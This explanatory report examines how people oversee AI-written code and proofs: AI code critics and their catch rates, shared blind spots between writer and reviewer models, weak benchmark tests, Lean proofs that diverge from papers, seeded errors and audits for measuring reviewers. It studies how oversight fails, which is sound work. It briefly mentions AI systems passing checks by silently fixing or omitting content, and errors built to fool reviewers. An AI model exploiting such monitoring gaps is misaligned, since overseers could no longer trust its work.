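People who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and much more thorough than those of people working alone. The edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided people. These contractors often deleted comments and added them less often, so their main contribution was to filter out mistakes.

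OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, another person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. These two figures don't measure how much a critique helps a person notice errors, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which probably contained more errors to begin with.

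### How comments direct the reviewer's attention

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how starting from an AI review affects professional developers. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults, some alone, some with comments from GPT-4, and some with a review that was presented as automatic and listed every planted fault.

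The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but they tended to concentrate on the lines it had flagged. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but no more of the serious ones. Even the complete list didn't save them time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so the result for serious faults may be out of date. The result for the complete list depends less on the model, since that list already included every planted fault. But the longest program had only 528 lines, and a list of faults might save more time on a code change that takes hours to read.

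### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not open other files. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. This reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. If a change renames a setting, the reviewer can find another file that still uses the old name. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw little more than the changed lines. Further training for code review improved the results again.

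OpenAI prioritized precision (the share of comments that are correct) over the catch rate, reasoning that developers stop using a tool that interrupts them with too many wrong or trivial comments. Developers can change this balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and serious problems, or as many as possible. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses more sensitive checks, since a false alarm in training does not take up a developer's time.

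By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex's cloud service. The person responsible changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The gap may exist because comments on AI-written code are less accurate, or because people are less willing to revise code they did not write.

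### Calculating the value of a comment

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value, which they define as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a wrong one wastes another 10. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

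60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 15

The comment is therefore worth making if *p* is greater than 15/70, or about 21%. A comment with a 46% chance of being correct has an expected value of about 17 minutes.

The threshold depends heavily on how long the check takes. If it takes 20 minutes, comments must be correct more than 43% of the time. In a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), the post's lead author described comments that looked wrong at first and took an hour's investigation to prove right. A comment that saves 60 minutes but takes an hour to check saves no time overall, even if it is correct. The same is true of a comment about a typo that saves five minutes and takes five to check.

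The formula also omits errors that the critic never raises. Imagine two critics that review 100 changes containing 20 bugs, with the original costs:

| | Selective critic | Broad critic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments made | 10 | 40 |
| Correct comments | 9 | 16 |
| Average value per comment | 48 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Total value | 480 minutes | 520 minutes |
| Bugs not raised | 11 | 4 |

The selective critic's comments are far better, but it misses nearly three times as many bugs as the broad critic. OpenAI favors it because developers might soon ignore the broad critic, which is wrong 24 times out of 40. But suppose a reviewer working without a critic would have found three of the 11 bugs that the selective critic missed, and now misses them too because they read less carefully after a critic has checked the code. Under the same assumptions, those three bugs would add another 180 minutes,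 which the formula does not count.

### Checking with less computation than writing

OpenAI argues that checking work is usually easier than producing it, including for AI systems, which can often check code with less computation than they need to write it. To test this, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They gave a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, different amounts of computation to find them again.

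The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms. However, the reviewer found fewer of the known problems in AI-written code, the fastest-growing kind, than in human-written code. Its catch rate on AI-written code also fell faster as the computation budget shrank.

This test favours checking, because a similar model had already found every problem in it. Bugs that the earlier reviewer missed may take much more computation to find, or neither model may be able to find them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show whether new problems the reviewer reports are real.

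### Tests on bugs that people found

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 tasks built from bugs that people had found in 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change was merged, and in the rest, people discovered it later. The researchers gave the AI reviewers the original change without telling them that it contained a bug.

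The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5 running in the Copilot command-line tool, identified the known bug within its first five comments 71.9% of the time, for about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Results were up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. The set was built so that people had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half. The AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, so the estimate combines all of the first half with 64.2% of the second. This assumes that people would still find the same bugs after reading the AI's comments, which is doubtful because the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study concentrated on the flagged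 lines.

When the AI reviewer missed a bug, it had usually opened the faulty file but failed to recognize the problem. Across six leading models, it opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, its comments on the file were about something else. A person who dismissed those comments might wrongly conclude that the file was fine.

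Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot. The test also did not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and nobody checked whether the comments that did not match the known bug were correct.

### What a clean review is worth

When an AI critic finds nothing, people may assume that nothing is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz said in her talk that people were already starting to rely on the AI reviewer to verify code. OpenAI responds that the AI reviewer supports human judgement and is one of several safeguards. It also reports that merged pull requests now need fewer follow-up bug fixes, but gives no figures.

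*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how often an AI reviewer approves faulty code. The study used 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a further check classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

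| Reviewer | Wrong changes approved at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers approved 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Greater effort helped, but even at the best setting they approved nearly half of the wrong changes.

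These figures can be used to estimate how much a clean review lowers the chance that a change is wrong. Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary ones, so 167 of every 1,000 such changes would be wrong. At the average rates, the reviewers would approve about 98 of those, along with about 761 correct changes. A clean review would therefore reduce the chance that a change is wrong from about 17% to 11%. Even a reviewer that matched the best setting's 45% and raised no false alarms would only reduce it to about 8%.

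The real catch rates may be better than this. For 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of those approvals could be reasonable. Without these 32, the study no longer supports the conclusion that greater effort improves the catch rate. The sample was also small and came from one project. All three models judged changes that had already passed tests, which are presumably harder to judge than the average faulty change.

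### Shared blind spots

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. If that model misunderstands how a library handles dates, it may introduce a bug when writing and approve the same bug when reviewing. Adding critics helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Two critics that each miss 30% of errors would together miss 9% if their mistakes were independent, but 30% if they missed exactly the same errors.

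Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this directly. Instead, they compare the reviewer's results on Codex-written and human-written code, consider them similar, and conclude that oversight has not weakened meaningfully. But the 46% and 53% rates cover only comments the reviewer made. A shared blind spot produces no comment, so it could grow without lowering either figure. To detect it, OpenAI would need a set of Codex's mistakes that people or tests had found independently.

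For *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers collected 89 pieces of AI-written code whose security flaws they could prove mathematically, then asked each model to look for vulnerabilities in its own code. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, which suggests that a model can often detect its own mistakes. The instruction to look for security flaws may have helped, and because all the code was vulnerable, the results do not show how many false alarms the models would raise on safe code.

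An AI critic can also miss the same error in repeated reviews. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five planted bugs of a familiar kind, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Its detection rates for bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate values, such as interest rates, between known points. All five reviews raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

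An organisation could ask a different company's model to review the code, but evidence that this helps is limited. Yang and colleagues found that combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average catch rate from 57.3% to 60.8%. Combining reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%, so using different models brought no additional benefit. But they did not compare reviewers by which model had written the code, which is the most important comparison here.

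The same text can also mislead different models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code should do, but the code did something else. All the models accepted the code. When a second model does find more errors, it may do so because it is more capable, not because it makes different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges that its comparison of reviewers cannot separate these explanations.

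### Comments acted on and bugs prevented

A developer who changes code after a comment may have fixed a serious bug, improved a variable's name or made a needless change to end the discussion. Studies of public projects also count success in different ways. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted a comment as resolved when someone marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub, and used a language model to sort the comments by subject. The last column below combines these results.

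| AI reviewer | Comments | Marked resolved | Resolved and about a functional defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 13% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 59% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 49% |

Copilot has the highest resolution rate but the lowest share of comments that led to a resolved defect report, because many of its comments are about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. A person can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, so even the last column does not count bugs prevented. Developers also accept some comments without marking them as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues found 114 such comments in a sample of 470 unresolved comments with replies.

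Other measures give much lower figures. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that had received feedback from developers. The developers accepted 36.4% of these comments and rejected 56.3%. Common reasons for rejecting a comment were that it was wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. In a study of 300 projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions.

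Acting on a comment also takes time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an earlier study of projects at one company, found that pull requests took longer to close overall after the company introduced an AI reviewer, possibly because developers were fixing the issues it raised. Most developers thought the tool improved quality, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that it saved time.

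OpenAI's report of fewer follow-up bug fixes comes closer to measuring bugs prevented, but without a comparison group, some or all of the drop may be due to better code-writing models rather than the AI reviewer. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review spread while reverts stayed flat, but human review changed at the same time. A company could get a clearer answer by withholding AI review from a random share of pull requests and counting the bugs people later find in each group. If 2% of changes normally led to a later bug and AI review halved that rate, about 2,300 pull requests in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

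## Tests and proof checkers that shrink what a person must read

Tests and proof checkers apply fixed rules, unlike an AI critic, whose opinion can change from one run to the next. A person writes a specification, a precise description of what a correct result must satisfy, and a program checks the work against it. The person then has to check the specification rather than the work. This saves effort if the specification is much shorter, but the program won't check anything the specification leaves out.

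### What a software test can establish

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result against the specification. Suppose an AI agent writes 200 lines of code to sort lists of numbers. Instead of reading all of it, a reviewer could require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input. A computer can check both conditions on 10,000 random lists, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the conditions are right.

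If the reviewer forgets the second condition, a function that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list is never out of order. Even with both conditions, the code might fail on a list longer than any the computer tried, or be too convoluted for anyone to maintain.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an agent a real problem from a project's history and runs tests on its solution. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the tests.

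They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of these changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is harder to test for. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

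### When the tests are wrong

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, classifying 200 (27.4% of all public tasks) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

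| Fault | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular way of writing the code, which the instructions do not mention | Correct solutions fail |
| The instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce | Reasonable solutions fail |
| The tests cover too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
| The instructions mislead the agent or contradict the tests | Solutions that follow the instructions fail |

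Tests that cover too little are the most dangerous for a reviewer who relies on them, because errors can get through without any test failing. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The engineers may sometimes have been wrong, but the difference suggests that AI-assisted review of tests may miss the gaps that let errors through. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

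*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original developers had chosen. The 15% to 24% range leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, so it is compatible with OpenAI's figure.

The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either with incomplete solutions or by guessing or remembering details missing from the instructions. OpenAI explains that developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, so they were never meant to recognise every correct solution.

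### How Lean checks a proof

Tests can try only some inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Lean translates a proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions (axioms) and earlier results. The reviewer has to trust the kernel but not the source of the proof, which may be a person, a language model or a blind search.

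A writer can leave a step unproved by marking it with the keyword "sorry", so a finished proof must contain no such steps. It must also add no axioms of its own. A program can check both conditions, but the reviewer still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system writes it in Lean like this:

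```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n > 2) (h₂ : Even n) (h₃ : Nat.Prime n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q
```

The first line assumes that a whole number *n* is greater than 2, even and prime. The second line states the conclusion, that *n* is the sum of two primes, *p* and *q*. The assumption that *n* is prime is a mistake. The only even prime is 2, which the first condition excludes, so the theorem applies to no numbers. In logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean's kernel will correctly accept a proof of a few lines that never considers sums of primes.

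A reviewer can find this mistake by trying an example such as 10. The conjecture covers 10 because it is even and greater than 2, but the theorem doesn't because 10 is not prime. Looking for an example that satisfies every assumption reveals contradictions, but not every bad statement. If the mistaken assumption were that *n* is below 100, 10 would satisfy it, yet the theorem would cover only 48 even numbers.

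Definitions can cause similar trouble. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a familiar formula may not mean what a reader expects. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a Google DeepMind library of open problems written in Lean. The library relies on careful human review to catch such mistakes, and its maintainers also plan to use AlphaProof, an AI system that searches for proofs. If AlphaProof quickly proved a famous open problem, they would have good reason to reread the Lean statement and check it for mistakes.

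### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead.

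An AI system that translates a proof into Lean and revises the translation until Lean accepts it can repair or replace the original argument. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve this problem, because someone must then check that translation and compare it with the original.

The same paper found such differences in OpenAI's most prominent mathematical result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean proof. OpenAI's paper bounds one function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

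Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results cannot assume that Lean has verified it. The researchers found it slow and delicate to compare the paper with the Lean code by hand. ChatGPT identified each discrepancy in about three minutes, but only after they told it which part of the paper to examine.

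### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

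Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 manuscripts verified in Lean, or 22%, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The figures are compatible if each of the 372 families has one main result, since 42% of 372 is about 156, which is close to 162. The remaining manuscripts include consequences and alternative proofs.

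Experts can accept a main result verified in Lean once they are satisfied that its statement and definitions are right, but they have to follow the argument itself for main results that weren't verified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the three were withdrawn over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign, though an AI translating the proof into Lean might silently correct the sign.

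OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of them had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

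The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of results, which lack a Lean proof. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results were verified.

Lean also cannot determine whether a result matters. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have let experts start with the results whose logic a machine had already checked.

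Experts must also judge whether a result is new, since Lean will accept a correct proof of a theorem that is already known. In 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions unknown to the owner of a website that lists the problems.

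A correct proof may also be of little use if nobody can understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### What a specification costs

Let *S* be the time needed to write and check a specification, *v* the time to review an item without it, and *u* the time to review an item that a machine has already checked. For *n* items, the specification saves time if

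*n*(*v* − *u*) > *S*

If a set of tests takes ten hours to prepare and cuts each review from 60 minutes to 15, it saves more time than it took to prepare once 14 items have been reviewed. METR's results are a reason not to set *u* to zero, because somebody still has to read the code for faults that the tests do not cover. For a long mathematical proof, *n* may be only 1, but *v* could be weeks of an expert's time, so a one-page formal statement can be worth several days' work.

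Formal proofs are becoming easier to write. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But checking specifications still takes considerable human effort. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks to find out whether the tests and instructions were sound, a total of 1,430 separate reviews.

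### Work that has no complete specification

Sorting, file conversion and many calculations suit machine checking because people can define a correct result in advance. In other work, a machine can check only some parts:

| Work | What a machine can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advice | Quotations match their sources and budgets add up | Whether the policy's benefits justify its costs |
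| Medical judgement | A dose is within the permitted range | Whether the treatment suits this patient |
| Open-ended research | The code runs and reproduces the reported figures | Whether the question and the interpretation are sound |

People who agree on every fact in a policy report may still disagree about who should bear the costs. A patient may prefer a less effective treatment with milder side effects, and no general dosing rule can settle that choice. In open-ended research, part of the job is finding out which question to ask, so nobody can write a complete specification at the start.

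Partial checks are still worthwhile. If software has confirmed the totals in a budget proposal, experts can spend their time on its assumptions instead. But a team that treats passing the check as the only standard may get worse work. For instance, if every claim in a policy report must have a matching quotation, an AI system can pass by leaving out an important objection that is hard to source.

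## Keeping reviewers attentive and measuring what they catch

Reviewers still have to judge whatever tests and proof checkers cannot settle, and an organisation can measure how well they do it. The most direct method is to seed the work with known errors and count how many they catch. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, note that this idea is older than airport security. In 1964 the psychologist Broadbent was discussing similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many airports now routinely test their screeners this way.

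### Seeded errors in airport screening

Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners know about the test but not which bags are included, so they press the same button whenever they suspect a prohibited item. The system then shows whether the threat was artificial and records the catch. The screener inspects the bag again without the inserted picture, in case it also contains a real threat.

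Projection also shows screeners threats more often, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, projection gives screeners frequent feedback that they would otherwise lack. The measured catch rate therefore applies to people who expect to be tested, and it might fall unnoticed if the airport stopped the tests.

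Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues used 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to examine whether the scores reflect real skill (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). They first split each screener's results in half and checked whether people who did well in one half also did well in the other. This comparison gives the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that comes from real differences between people rather than chance.

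About 100 seeded images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough division into stronger and weaker performers. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. When a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability rises to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The airport inserted a threat into 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect more than 13,000 bags to see 390. The images must also be hard enough to keep the average catch rate below 90%, because otherwise the scores are too similar to distinguish one screener from another.

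The researchers then compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on projected images predicted how well they did in these tests. Earlier research had found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another. The new result is useful support for the method, though it comes from a single airport.

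Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the projected threat images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Similarly, if someone plants a bug written in a different style from the surrounding code, reviewers may catch it because of the style, and the catch rate will look too high. Real AI mistakes that people have already confirmed would make better test items.

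Reviewers also learn what to expect if the same errors keep coming back. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the threats screeners need to find. The airport Buser and colleagues studied kept about 1,000 images in each library and replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

A review tool also has to remove each seeded error after the reviewer's decision, so that nobody uses the faulty report or program. It needs some items known to be correct as well, to show when reviewers raise false alarms.

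### What 14 out of 20 means

A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, but could have been lucky or unlucky. To find the plausible range, one can ask which true catch rates *c* would make this result unsurprising. At the usual 95% level, they are the ones that satisfy

|0.70 − *c*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/20)

This holds for values from about 48% to 85%. The same score could therefore come from someone who misses half of all errors or from someone who misses one in seven. More seeded errors narrow the range:

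| Seeded errors caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

If a reviewer checks 50 items a day and 2% of them contain seeded errors, the reviewer will take four working weeks to see 20 seeded errors and twenty weeks to see 100. By then the AI system may have changed. Ten such reviewers would together see 100 in two weeks, so a team can learn whether its review works before it can rank its members. The confidence interval for the team's pooled catch rate will be too narrow if the reviewers all see the same few errors, because one deceptive error could fool everyone.

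A reviewer who catches 90% of errors still misses one in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor reviewing. Three misses in a row are much stronger evidence, because the same reviewer would miss all three only once in a thousand such runs.

### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

Two people who review the same material separately can estimate how many errors both have missed, without planting test errors. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ana found 6 of the 10 errors on Ben's list, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If her 12 are 60% of the total, there are about 20 errors. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain.

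In general, if two reviewers find *a* and *b* errors with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If the lists had shared five errors, the estimate would have been 24 errors, with 7 missed by both reviewers. If they had shared seven, it would have been about 17 errors, with 2 missed by both.

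The calculation assumes that Ana is just as likely to find an error that Ben missed as one that he found. This is seldom true, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose the document also contains ten errors in tax law, a subject neither reviewer knows. Their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, and they would have missed 14 errors instead of 4. Obvious errors also make the estimate too low, because both reviewers find them and the large overlap makes each reviewer look more thorough than they are.

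The estimate is therefore usually too low. It can be too high if the reviewers divide the work, for example if one checks the figures and the other the wording, because few errors will then be on both lists. The pair can also be a person and an AI critic, as long as the person finishes reviewing before reading the critic's comments.

### Warning signs in ordinary records

Review software already records how long people take and how often they reject something. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. A falling rate of disagreement with the AI may also be a sign of fatigue. Their new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake, and whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

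All of these patterns can have harmless causes. Reviewers get faster with practice, and they should reject less when the AI improves. A few records are hard to explain this way, such as an approval of a 2,000-word report 20 seconds after the reviewer opened it. In less obvious cases, the organisation can plant more errors for a while. If the catch rate hasn't fallen, the reviewer has probably just become quicker.

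Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. They also refer to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. For example, a reviewer who must spend five minutes on each item can leave it open while doing something else. If only 2% of items contain errors but reviewers must reject 5%, even a perfect reviewer has to reject three correct items in every hundred.

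Seeded errors are harder to game, but reviewers can still do it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores. If the score counts only catches, a screener can raise it by flagging more bags, which sends more harmless ones for a search.

### Comprehension audits

A reviewer may approve sound work without understanding it, and catch rates and review times don't measure understanding. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed that independent auditors question people about AI-assisted work they have accepted. They designed these comprehension audits for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and increasingly helps build its successors.

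The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. After studying the code and records, they question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it the AI did. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes, with short notice that makes cramming difficult. Participants may use AI to find and display parts of their work but not to produce answers.

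Every important question about the design, the software's behaviour and the process behind it must have at least one participant who can answer it thoroughly. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field generally understands.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the contributors stop developing that work, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit's authority to release anything is suspended, and it must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The proposal rules out disciplining individuals.

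If a share *f* of the company's work would fail an audit, *n* random audits have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a general loss of understanding but could easily miss one team that has lost track of its work.

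Nobody has yet piloted the idea. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They acknowledge that if it found no gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood everything or the audits were ineffective. Auditing a few people who had only skimmed the work they were asked about could help settle that. Even a reliable audit would not measure a catch rate, since someone can explain a program's design perfectly and still overlook a wrong sign in one line.

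### Making people think first

Measurement can reveal inattention, but something else has to reduce it. Mitchell and colleagues compiled a catalogue of measures for this purpose without testing any of them. The support for some of the main ones varies:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's, or choosing whether to see it | Tested in an experiment on over-reliance |
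| Seeded errors | Tested in airports as a measure of skill |
| Breaks and rotation | Common in airports, with little agreement on the best interval |
| Regular practice without AI | Experiments on how AI use weakens learning |
| Keeping reviewers independent of those who gain by approval | Reasoning about incentives |

Recording a judgement first is a cognitive forcing function, a device that makes people think before they accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with about 200 crowd workers according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. This result covers the designs as a group, so it does not show how much each one contributes.

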